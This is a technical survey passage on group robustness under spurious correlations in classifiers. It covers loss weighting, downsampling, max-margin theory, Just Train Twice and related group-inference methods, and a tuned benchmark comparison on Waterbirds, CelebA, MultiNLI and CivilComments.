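Networks trained with different weightings also agreed on individual test images about as often (82%) as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The first figure is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes over nine runs, while the second compares single runs.

Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. A penalty on large parameters preserved some of the loss weights' influence, and so did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

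The effect of weighting can take a long time to fade. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes over the data, but the most heavily weighted BERT models needed more than 100 before their predictions settled. A short training run may therefore end while the weighting still affects predictions.

### Why the maximum-margin classifier ignores weights

The mathematics is simplest for logistic regression without regularization. The class y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of θ · x. The margin of example i is yᵢ θ · xᵢ, which is positive when the prediction is right. The data are separable if some θ gets every training example right. Doubling such a θ doubles every margin and lowers every loss. The loss has no minimum, so training keeps making θ longer, although only its direction affects the predictions.

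Write θ = R · u, where u has length 1. For large margins the logistic loss is almost exactly exp(−margin), so example i contributes

wᵢ · exp(−R · yᵢ u · xᵢ) = exp(−R · [yᵢ u · xᵢ − (log wᵢ)/R]).

Weighting an example by wᵢ has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by (log wᵢ)/R. The largest and smallest weights on Waterbirds differ by a factor of 62, whose logarithm is 4.1, so their shifts differ by 0.41 when R is 10 and by 0.004 when R is 1,000. As R grows, the effect of the weights shrinks to zero and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum. The direction u therefore approaches the maximum-margin classifier, the one whose smallest margin is as large as possible.

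Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a shorter argument. With whole-number weights, weighting an example by 5 is the same as including five copies of it. The copies lie at the same point, so the maximum-margin classifier doesn't change. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal theory of the fading that Byrd and Lipton had observed, covering both how training proceeds and how well the result generalizes. A penalty on large parameters interferes with the argument because it keeps R from growing. Deleting an example differs from giving it a small weight because the classifier no longer has to get that example right.

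### Wider networks on CelebA and Waterbirds

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested what this means for groups by training a small image network, ResNet10, on CelebA with group upweighting and varying its width from 1 to 96. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data and misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group, but it had the lowest worst-group test error, at 25.6%. Wider networks fitted every training example, and their worst-group test error rose above 60%, even though their average error was lower.

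For Waterbirds, they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained logistic regression on random combinations of its outputs. With 90 of these random features, the upweighted classifier had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Among classifiers with enough features to fit all the training images, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

Downsampling reversed the pattern, so larger models did better on the worst group as well as on average. A large CelebA network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small network trained with upweighting. Their average errors were almost equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. If the worst group in both cases was the 180 blond men in the test set, the 10.5-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors.

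With these wide networks, the measured value of domain labels therefore depends on how the labels are used. Upweighting gave a worst-group accuracy below 40%, while unweighted ERM stayed below 50% at every width, so comparing these two would have made the labels seem useless. Downsampling with the same labels reached 84.9%.

The comparison puts upweighting at a disadvantage, though, because Sagawa and colleagues did not stop these runs at the best validation score and used weak regularization or none in their main experiments. In the earlier Group DRO experiments, an upweighted ResNet-50 with tuned regularization and early stopping had a worst-group error of 16.7% on CelebA, close to the 15.1% in this comparison, although the networks differ. In separate runs by Sagawa and colleagues, a much stronger penalty helped large upweighted models on both datasets but lowered their average accuracy.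 Downsampled models did well at most penalty strengths, so part of downsampling's reputation may come from needing less tuning. Idrissi and colleagues later measured its stability over long training.

### Which examples a network has to memorize

Fitting every example does not in itself force a network to rely on the background. It could recognise the birds and memorize the few pictures it still gets wrong. To explain why it tends not to, Sagawa and colleagues analyse a linear classifier whose input has three parts:

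- a core feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y and variance σ²_core, where y is the class
- a spurious feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean a and variance σ²_spu, where a is the domain (also +1 or −1)
- N noise features, each with mean zero and variance σ²_noise/N.

The noise features carry no information about class or domain, but they make memorization possible. When N is large, the noise vectors of any two examples are almost perpendicular, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to θ changes that example's score and hardly affects any other. Changing the score by c this way adds about c²/σ²_noise to the squared length of θ, so each memorized example makes θ longer.

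The length matters because the maximum-margin classifier points in the same direction as the shortest θ that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Training without regularization therefore favours solutions that memorize little. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the minority examples, where the feature points the wrong way. A classifier that relies on the core feature has to memorize every example, from any group, whose core feature happens to be misleading. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for a nearly noiseless spurious feature and a noisy core feature,

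shortest squared length using the spurious feature ≤ A + B · n_min/σ²_noise,

squared length using the core feature ≥ C · n/σ²_noise,

where n_min is the number of minority examples, n is the total, and A, B and C are constants.

Waterbirds has 4,795 images, 240 of them in minority groups. Suppose the core feature has a standard deviation of 1, so that it is on the wrong side of zero for 16% of examples. A model that relies on the spurious feature then has to memorize the 240 minority images, and one that relies on the core feature has to memorize about 761 images, so the spurious solution requires less memorization. Downsampling leaves 224 images. Of these, 112 belong to minority groups but only about 36 have a misleading core feature, so the core solution now requires less memorization. Upweighting doesn't change the number of images that either solution has to memorize.

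Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise for an extreme case. It assumes that at most 1 in 2,001 training examples are minority examples, that there are at least 100 of them, that σ²_core is at least 1, and that σ²_spu and σ²_noise are small. With enough noise features, the maximum-margin classifier then has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 with high probability, which is worse than random guessing. If the minority share is exactly 1 in 2,001, σ²_core is 1 and the spurious feature has no noise, the upweighted classifier without any noise features has a worst-group error below 1/4 in the limit of many examples.

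Minority examples are about 1 in 20 in Waterbirds, so the theorem does not cover that dataset. At milder imbalances, the explanation rests on simulations with 3,000 examples, 10% of them from minority groups. In these simulations, upweighted models had a worst-group error of 28.5% at the best size and about 55% when very large. Increasing model size no longer raised worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues balanced the groups, removed the information from the spurious feature, or made that feature noisy enough relative to the core feature.

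The simulations assume that a network relies on the spurious feature rather than the core feature because the spurious feature is less noisy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that the reason might instead be that the core feature is more complex.

### The outermost examples of a large group

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric explanation that involves no noise features. Two classes lie on a line, a large one centred at −μ and a small one at +μ. If they don't overlap in the training data, the maximum-margin boundary depends only on the rightmost example of the large class and the leftmost example of the small class, and lies halfway between them.

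A large sample usually has more extreme values than a small one. A standard normal variable exceeds 2.1 about once in 56 draws and 3.4 about once in 3,498. If two classes have 56 and 3,498 examples, the larger one pushes the boundary about two thirds of a standard deviation towards the smaller one, which causes more errors on the smaller class. Discarding examples until the classes are the same size moves the boundary back to the middle, apart from random variation. If the values were uniformly distributed, both samples would reach almost to the edge of their range, so the boundary would already be near the middle and downsampling would not help.

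(The abstract attributes the effect to heavy tails, but the normal distribution has light tails in the usual terminology. The proof needs the largest value to keep growing noticeably with sample size.)

With four groups, the imbalance tilts the boundary as well as shifting it. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that, as the majority groups grow, ERM converges to a classifier that uses the spurious feature, provided the extremes of the majority groups reach beyond those of the minority groups by more than the distance between the two domains in feature space. When the difference in reach becomes negligible relative to that distance, ERM converges to the classifier that uses only the core feature. Both results assume a linear maximum-margin classifier, separable data and groups of identical, symmetric shape.

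The condition for failure is hard to meet. With normal features and groups of 3,498 and 56, the difference in reach is about 1.3 standard deviations, so the theorem would apply only if land and water backgrounds overlapped heavily, and a network can usually tell them apart easily. The mechanism may still contribute, which is all Chaudhuri and colleagues claim for real data. They reduced the last-layer features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 to four combinations that retained about 99% of the variance. Refitting the last layer on downsampled data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. Histograms of the main Waterbirds feature also showed tails, unlike a uniform distribution. These results agree with the theory, but the gains were about as large with all 2,048 features, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tails.

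### When no method can do much better

Downsampling may also do well because the discarded examples contained little information about the minority. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, study how far any algorithm's error must exceed the lowest achievable error on the hardest problem of a given kind. In the problems they consider, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the probabilities change gradually with the input, and half of the test examples come from the minority.

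If the minority is a class, the excess error of the best algorithm is at least (1/600) · n_min^(−1/3), however many majority examples it has. Even given the exact distribution of the majority class, an algorithm must use the minority examples to estimate where the minority class is more common. A simple method achieves the same rate by downsampling, dividing the interval into about n_min^(1/3) bins, and predicting the more common class in each bin. At this rate, halving the excess error takes eight times as many minority examples.

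If the minority is a domain, majority examples can help wherever the two domains contain similar inputs. Chatterji and colleagues assume that an input has the same class probabilities in both domains and measure their overlap by τ, which runs from 0 for completely separate domains to 1 for identical ones. The lower bound becomes

excess error ≥ 1 / (200 · [(2 − τ) · n_min + τ · n_maj]^(1/3)).

Downsampling has the best possible rate when τ is small compared with n_min/n_maj. Waterbirds has 240 minority and 4,555 majority examples, a ratio of 5%. An overlap of τ = 10% would lower the bound by about a fifth compared with no overlap, so the majority examples could help somewhat.

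These theorems give rates only up to a constant factor, so they cannot settle a difference of a few points between two methods. They also don't show that upweighting is worse than downsampling. They cover the worst case, and fine-tuning language models on MultiNLI seems to be an easier case. Chatterji and colleagues list 68.9% for downsampling there, from the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, and 78.0% for the best method, so the discarded sentence pairs evidently contained useful information.

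Their own experiment used upweighting and early stopping to train networks to recognise cats and dogs from 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, a fifth of them held out for validation. Adding dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding cats brought little or no gain and sometimes lowered it. A shortage of minority examples therefore also limits upweighting with early stopping.

### Losses that keep the weights alive

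Wang and colleagues blame the loss function for the failure of upweighting. The weights disappear because the logistic loss falls exponentially as the margin grows. They replace its tail with a power such as 1/z, where z is the margin. Making θ ten times longer then divides every example's loss by about ten, and the ratios between the weighted losses stay the same. The limiting direction minimizes

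Σᵢ wᵢ / (yᵢ u · xᵢ),

which still contains the weights.

They prove that this loss can bring the test error to zero as the problem grows, for two classes that form separate clusters in a space with far more dimensions than examples. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. The proof requires much larger weights than usual. If one class is τ times as common as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about τ³, or 1,000 for an imbalance of 10 to 1.

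The experiments used smaller exponents, 2 for CelebA and 1.5 for cats and dogs, because larger ones made training unstable. The CelebA runs used 2% of the training set, which included only 33 blond men. When networks were trained past the point of fitting every training example, the new loss with weights significantly outperformed the standard loss with weights on both datasets, by up to 9 points. When Wang and colleagues stopped training early, the advantage remained significant only for cats and dogs. They describe the standard loss with downsampling as a strong baseline on both datasets.

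*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization (2021)* proposes a different change, the vector-scaling loss, which multiplies the classifier's score by a constant for each class or group before applying the exponential. Unlike a weight, this multiplier still has an effect when θ is very long, and in linear models it gives the minority a wider margin. The loss also adds settings to tune. In the cats-and-dogs comparison by Wang and colleagues, it reached 58.6% with settings from the published range. A wider search added about 10 points, which put it 2 points ahead of their own loss. When the imbalance is between groups, both remedies need the same group labels as ordinary upweighting.

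### Between the two extremes

Last-layer retraining often falls between unlimited data and a perfect fit, with somewhat more examples than features. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, work out the best weight for this case. They assume two classes with normally distributed features, equal noise in every direction and a squared loss. For d features, n₊ minority examples and n₋ majority examples, all of them large, their formula for the minority weight simplifies to

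(2n₋ − d) / (2n₊ − d).

When d is small, the weight is the usual ratio of class sizes, n₋/n₊. Otherwise it is the ratio after subtracting d/2 from each class size, as if fitting the noise had used up that many examples, which takes a larger share of the smaller class. With 400 majority examples, 100 minority examples and d = 100 features, the weight is 7 instead of 4. This weight equalizes the two error rates and, under a plausible monotonicity assumption, also minimizes the larger one. If the minority has no more than d/2 examples, no finite weight equalizes the errors.

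The same theory predicts more error from downsampling than from the best weight, because downsampling discards useful data. In the example with 500 points, if each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint, the formulas give an error of 5.5% in both classes with the best weight and 9.1% after downsampling. The gap shrinks as the number of examples per feature grows.

This appears to contradict Holstege and colleagues, who found that weights should be closer to equal when data are scarce. But they chose weights to minimize the average loss, while Stromberg and colleagues minimized the error of the worse class. The second objective is closer to worst-group accuracy, although the formula covers classes and not the groups within them.

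On real images, d is hard to choose because most last-layer features carry very little information. Stromberg and colleagues count the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance, and find three for a CelebA task of recognising straight hair, which 21% of the people have. With d = 3 and 20 retraining images, the formula gives a weight of 5.3 instead of 3.8, and the larger weight led to a much lower worst-class error. With 1,000 images the two weights are nearly equal, but neither worked best, possibly because the validation images used for retraining differed slightly from the test images.

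## Just Train Twice: guessing the minority from a model's mistakes

Upweighting or downsampling groups requires knowing which training examples belong to the minority. In 2021, Liu and colleagues presented a way to guess them, Just Train Twice (JTT), at the machine learning conference ICML. JTT trains a first model briefly, treats the training examples that model gets wrong as the likely minority, and trains a second model with more weight on those examples. Later papers copied its form of comparison, with ERM at the bottom, Group DRO at the top and the new method in between. Newer methods have since outperformed JTT, and it now appears mostly as a baseline.

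### The procedure and its assumption

JTT has four steps:

1. Train a network by ERM for a small number of passes, T.
2. Collect every training example that it misclassifies. This is the error set.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network by ERM on the new set.

These two settings, T and λ, are the only additions to ordinary training, and λ = 1 gives ERM again. Liu and colleagues chose T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for the two language benchmarks.

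The method assumes that a network follows the spurious cue early in training. If the first model judged birds by their background alone, it would misclassify exactly the landbirds on water and the waterbirds on land, and the error set would be a perfect list of the minority. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, work out what happens when the model follows the cue imperfectly. Suppose a share ρ of the examples has the usual link between class and domain, and the model's answer agrees with the cue with probability 1 − ε. The model then gets a fraction ε of the majority wrong and a fraction 1 − ε of the minority, so

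minority share of the error set = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 0.02, the minority makes up 72% of the error set. With ε = 0.05, it makes up only half, because the majority is 19 times as large, so even a low error rate there produces many mistakes.

### The error set on Waterbirds

Liu and colleagues report how much more common each group is in the error set than in the training data. These figures and the group sizes let us estimate how many examples from each group are in the error set.

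| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images after copying (λ = 100) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,894 | 73.0% | 12.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 7,015 | 3.8% | 23.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 4,907 | 1.2% | 16.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 137 | 14,620 | 22.0% | 48.0% |

The error set contains 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 69 of the 184 landbirds on water. The other 141 images come from the majority groups, and nearly all of them are waterbirds on water. The minority share is therefore about 46%, well short of 72%. Liu and colleagues suspect class imbalance is the cause. Waterbirds are the rarer class, so a briefly trained model may tend to predict "landbird".

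The counts do not distinguish images that are hard to recognise from images with the wrong class label, and wrong labels could do a lot of damage. If 1% of the landbirds on land were labelled "waterbird", a model that follows the background would predict "landbird" for those 35 images. JTT would count these predictions as mistakes and add thousands of copies of the images to the training set.

Although the guesses are rough, the copying nearly removes the link between background and class. In the original data, 85% of the birds on water and 2% of the birds on land are waterbirds. After copying, the figures are 68% and 56%.

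This also explains why the surplus waterbirds on water are useful. When Liu and colleagues removed them from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. By the same arithmetic, without them only 13% of the birds on water would be waterbirds, against 56% on land, so the correlation between background and bird type would be reversed. The specific images JTT copies seem to matter much less, since replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

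In another test, Liu and colleagues used the true domain labels to upweight the minority groups and nothing else. This use of the true labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, far below the 86.7% and 81.1% that JTT reached with rough guesses.

Computing the error set only once also helps. Liu and colleagues tried updating it during the second training run, using the second model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 72.1% with one every 20, but 86.8% and 88.6% with updates every 30 and 50. An older method, CVaR DRO, trains on the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. On Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds on land in that fraction varied between 1% and 10% during training, whereas in JTT's error set it stayed at 19%. CVaR DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.9%.

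### Scores on the four benchmarks

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, for models tuned on validation sets with group labels.

| Benchmark | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% |

The four shares average 75%, which matches the figure in the paper's later version. The abstract by Liu and colleagues on the conference's page gives 85%.

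On CelebA, JTT also lowers average accuracy more than Group DRO does. ERM classifies 95.6% of the test photographs correctly, Group DRO 92.9% and JTT 88.0%. Over the four benchmarks, JTT's average accuracy is 4.2 points below ERM's.

The error sets vary much more in quality than in recall. In the next table, precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group on which ERM does worst, and recall is the share of that group that the error set contains. The sizes in the last column are approximations calculated from the other figures.

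| Benchmark | ERM's worst group | Share of training data | Precision | Recall | Size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 19.1% | 87.5% | 260 |
| CelebA | blond men | 0.9% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 14,000 |
| MultiNLI | neutral, with negation | 1.0% | 2.2% | 67.1% | 61,000 |
| CivilComments | toxic, mentions Christians | 0.9% | 7.8% | 96.9% | 30,000 |

On CelebA, about three quarters of the examples in the error set are blond women, who follow the usual link between hair colour and gender. JTT again seems to correct the class balance as well as the group balance.

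On CivilComments, copying the first model's mistakes six times does little more than upweight the toxic class, which needs no first model. The error set has about as many comments as the training set has toxic ones (30,515). Toxic comments about every identity are around 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, close to the maximum of 8.8 for a set made up entirely of toxic comments. The first model must therefore have called nearly everything non-toxic. Liu and colleagues note that simple class balancing does about as well as Group DRO on this benchmark. The 95% in the previous table is thus poor evidence that JTT can find hidden groups.

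### The validation labels that JTT still needs

Liu and colleagues chose all of JTT's settings, including T and λ, by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set. They also tried choosing them by average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent for both kinds of tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
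|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

When tuned without the labels, JTT loses 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA, and falls below the ERM model that Liu and colleagues tuned with labels. Tuning for the average tends to select weaker regularization and longer training, and upweighting loses its effect under those conditions.

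Fairly few labels are enough, however. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, JTT still reached 86.9%. With a twentieth it fell to 76.0%, which is not surprising, since 60 images include only about seven waterbirds on land. (The table's caption places this drop on CelebA, but it appears in the Waterbirds results.) On CelebA, a twentieth of the set, 993 photographs, worked as well as the whole. Group DRO with the usual validation set needs 5,994 domain labels on Waterbirds, so JTT came within five points of its accuracy with about 98% fewer labels. That is a strong result for so few labels, provided somebody already knows to label the background.

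### Other ways to guess the groups

Three other methods from 2020 also infer the missing information from a biased model, but they differ in what they take from it.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. They make the first one deliberately biased by replacing the usual loss with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual pull on the network and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%, so the network concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. The second network trains with the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

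loss of biased network / (loss of biased network + loss of second network).

Suppose the biased network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for a landbird on land and 0.05 for a landbird on water, while the second network gives 0.7 and 0.5. The landbird on land then gets a weight of 0.03, and the landbird on water gets 0.81. Unlike JTT's fixed list, these weights change throughout training.

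Learning from Failure's key result is on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which 99.5% of the training images of each digit have that digit's usual colour. On test images where digit and colour are unrelated, the method raised accuracy from 35.3% with ordinary training to 63.4%, above the 59.7% of Group DRO with true colour labels. These figures are average accuracy on a balanced test set, not worst-group accuracy. In the runs by Liu and colleagues, Learning from Failure scored below JTT on all four benchmarks and reached only 58.8% on CivilComments.

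Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the idea that a reliable feature has the same relation to the class in every environment, their word for domain. If Φ(x) is what a model extracts from the input, invariance requires

E[y | Φ(x), environment 1] = E[y | Φ(x), environment 2].

They train a reference model by ERM, freeze it, and search for the division of the training set into two environments that violates this equation most. If the reference model uses only the background, it makes the same prediction for all birds on water, and likewise for all birds on land. The worst division then puts the majority groups (waterbirds on water and landbirds on land) in one environment and the minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) in the other. They then train a second model on these environments with Group DRO or with a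 method that penalizes violations of invariance.

On Waterbirds this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, against 84.6% for Group DRO with true labels, closing 76% of the gap. JTT closed 75%, but both of Liu and colleagues' endpoints were higher. For CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used a faster approximation, which in practice split the comments into those that the reference model got right and those it got wrong, so the method used the same list as JTT.

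*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces GEORGE, a method that infers groups from a model's features, not directly from its mistakes. GEORGE trains a network by ERM, takes the features from just before the last layer, and clusters them separately within each class. The clusters then serve as the groups for Group DRO. The argument is that a model cannot treat two groups differently unless their features differ. If waterbirds on land have a much higher error rate than waterbirds on water, a larger share of them must lie on the wrong side of the decision boundary, so the two groups are at least partly separable.

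GEORGE used no group labels for validation either, and Sohoni and colleagues selected models by accuracy on the worst cluster. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, but only from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where Group DRO with true labels reached 89.3%. Poor clusters limited the gain on CelebA. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of its images. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a large pretrained image model instead, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, which closed 96% of the gap to Group DRO. The same features did worse than the original ones on the other datasets, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between them.

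### When mistakes do not reveal the minority

A model's mistakes can reveal the minority only if the cue is easier to learn than the class. Nam and colleagues showed this by swapping the two tasks on Colored MNIST. When 99% of the images had their digit's usual colour, a network trained to recognise digits scored 50.3% on the balanced test set, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise colours on the same images scored 99.97%, although the digit was an equally reliable cue. For the digit network, the loss on minority images rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on the majority was near zero. For the colour network, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable, so no method could have used them to pick out the minority.

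When ERM already works well, applying a correction can do harm. Creager and colleagues used a two-class version of the coloured digits and varied the share of wrong class labels. With 25% wrong labels, colour predicted the training label better than shape did, and their method reached 68.4% on test images where the colour link was reversed, compared with 13.8% for ERM. With under 10% wrong labels, shape was the better predictor. ERM then did well and their method failed, because the inferred environments led the second model to rely less on shape. A reference model programmed to use only colour worked at every noise level.

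MultiNLI lies between these extremes. Only 7% of its training pairs contain a negation word, so the model cannot use that cue on the rest. JTT's first model misclassified about 30% of training pairs, and the hardest group was only 2.2 times as common among these errors as in the training data. JTT also closed a smaller share of the gap on MultiNLI than on the other benchmarks.

The length of the first training run matters too. A network trained for long enough fits even the minority examples, so the error set shrinks towards nothing. If training stops too early, the mistakes do not yet help identify the minority. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when the first run lasted between 40 and 60 passes and worse outside that range. Creager and colleagues also found that a partly trained reference model worked better on Waterbirds. Training loss does not show when to stop, so in practice practitioners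 choose the length using the labelled validation set.

Minority examples can also be easy to classify. Garg and colleagues, whose own method sorts examples by whether a model gets them right, say such sorting fails when this happens. It happens to a mild degree in Waterbirds, where JTT's first model classified about 62% of the landbirds on water correctly, so those images received no extra weight. Garg and colleagues add that class imbalance can worsen the problem, because even at a low error rate, the errors from a very large easy group may outnumber the real minority.

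### As baselines in 2026

Recent papers still list these methods, often with scores from years earlier. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA for JTT, and 78.0% and 77.2% for Learning from Failure, all identical to the 2021 figures. Its own method, which generates extra training images, reaches 89.5% and 85.7%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* reports 83.8% and 81.5% for JTT, while the best method that trains without group labels reaches 90.9% and 90.4%, slightly above Group DRO. The JTT score it lists for CivilComments, 69.3%, matches the 2021 paper.

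Garg and colleagues mark the scores they copied from earlier papers. They list GEORGE at 76.2% and 53.7%, its scores from 2020. They list Environment Inference for Invariant Learning at 87.3% on Waterbirds, 8.6 points higher than Creager and colleagues originally reported.

Garg and colleagues ran JTT on two datasets that had no published JTT scores, giving it the same tuning budget as their own method, and it did worse than ERM on both. One is a digit task in which the numeral 8 is rare. ERM reached 93.9% on the worst group, which left JTT few mistakes to learn from, and JTT reached 92.2%. The other task is to decide whether a skin lesion is malignant, and many of the benign photographs contain coloured patches that a model can use as a cue. On images without a patch, JTT scored 0.862 and ERM 0.922, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Results on the four standard benchmarks may therefore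 overstate how well JTT works in general, and even on those, Idrissi and colleagues found an average gain of only 0.6 points over well-tuned ERM.

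## The data-balancing study: tuned baselines and labelled validation sets

Liu and colleagues reported that Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021, tuning every method equally extensively. By their average scores, Just Train Twice closes 9% of the gap, while balancing the classes, which doesn't require guessing groups, closes nearly 40%. Idrissi and colleagues also found that using a validation set without domain labels reduced performance by more than most of the differences between training methods.

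### Balancing by class and by group

The study compares ERM, Just Train Twice and Group DRO with four ways of balancing the data. One can balance either the classes or the groups, and do so by upweighting or by downsampling. Like Sagawa and colleagues, Idrissi and colleagues upweight by changing how often training draws an example. With K classes, class upweighting draws example i with probability 1/(K · size of its class). Downsampling works on classes as it does on groups, and happens once, before training starts. Only the group versions need domain labels. On Waterbirds, the methods give the four groups these shares of the training examples:

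| Training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Images available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 22.0% | 4,795 |
| Class upweighting | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 4,795 |
| Class downsampling | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2,226 |
| Group upweighting | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4,795 |
| Group downsampling | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 224 |

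Class balancing removes the surplus of landbirds but leaves the spurious correlation intact. The background still matches the class for 95% of the birds.

### Seven methods under one search

Idrissi and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the image datasets and BERT on the text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and batch size, and for Just Train Twice they also varied its two extra settings. They ran each combination five times, for 7,000 training runs in total. They picked the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so all seven methods needed domain labels for that set. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over the five runs in brackets.

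| Method | Domain labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 85.5 (1.0) | 79.7 (3.7) | 67.6 (1.2) | 61.3 (2.0) | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 85.6 (0.2) | 75.6 (7.7) | 67.5 (1.9) | 67.8 (1.6) | 74.1 |
| Class upweighting | no | 86.1 (0.7) | 82.9 (2.2) | 68.0 (1.9) | 67.5 (0.6) | 76.2 |
| Class downsampling | no | 82.4 (1.7) | 79.9 (3.3) | 64.9 (1.4) | 51.2 (3.0) | 69.6 |
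| Group upweighting | yes | 87.6 (1.6) | 84.3 (1.8) | 69.6 (1.0) | 72.0 (1.9) | 78.4 |
| Group downsampling | yes | 89.1 (1.1) | 85.6 (2.3) | 68.9 (0.8) | 71.8 (1.4) | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | yes | 87.1 (3.4) | 86.9 (1.1) | 78.0 (0.7) | 69.9 (1.2) | 80.5 |

The best method with domain labels in training beats the best one without them by 3.0 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 4.2 on CivilComments and 10.0 on MultiNLI. Group DRO ranks first only because of MultiNLI, since on the other three datasets it averages 81.3% and group downsampling averages 82.2%.

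The three classes of MultiNLI are almost equal in size, so class downsampling discards only 309 of the 206,175 training pairs. ERM, class upweighting and class downsampling are therefore practically the same method on this dataset, yet they score 67.6%, 68.0% and 64.9%. Luck in the random search can evidently produce a difference of 3 points, so differences of 3 or 4 points should be treated with caution. The advantage of the labelled methods is no larger than 3 points on Waterbirds and only slightly larger on CelebA and CivilComments, although it is in the same direction on every dataset.

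Group labels also made the methods easier to tune. On every dataset, the five best settings for each method that used these labels had test scores within 2.7 points of each other. The five best settings for class upweighting on CivilComments had scores ranging from 52.6% to 68.3%. Group downsampling was also faster, taking 5 minutes per pass over the data, compared with 39 for ERM and Group DRO and 74 for Just Train Twice.

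### Why Group DRO wins on MultiNLI

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic when the cue, negation, appears in only 7% of MultiNLI's training pairs. Balancing removes the link between negation and contradiction entirely, but downsampling discards 96% of the data to do so. They argue that upweighting has a similar effect because it works best when training stops after a few passes. Group DRO sets its weights based on the losses, so it can weaken the link without restricting the network as much. Their only illustration, which they call cherry-picked, is a sentence pair about coffee cups that Group DRO classified correctly and the two group-balancing methods misclassified.

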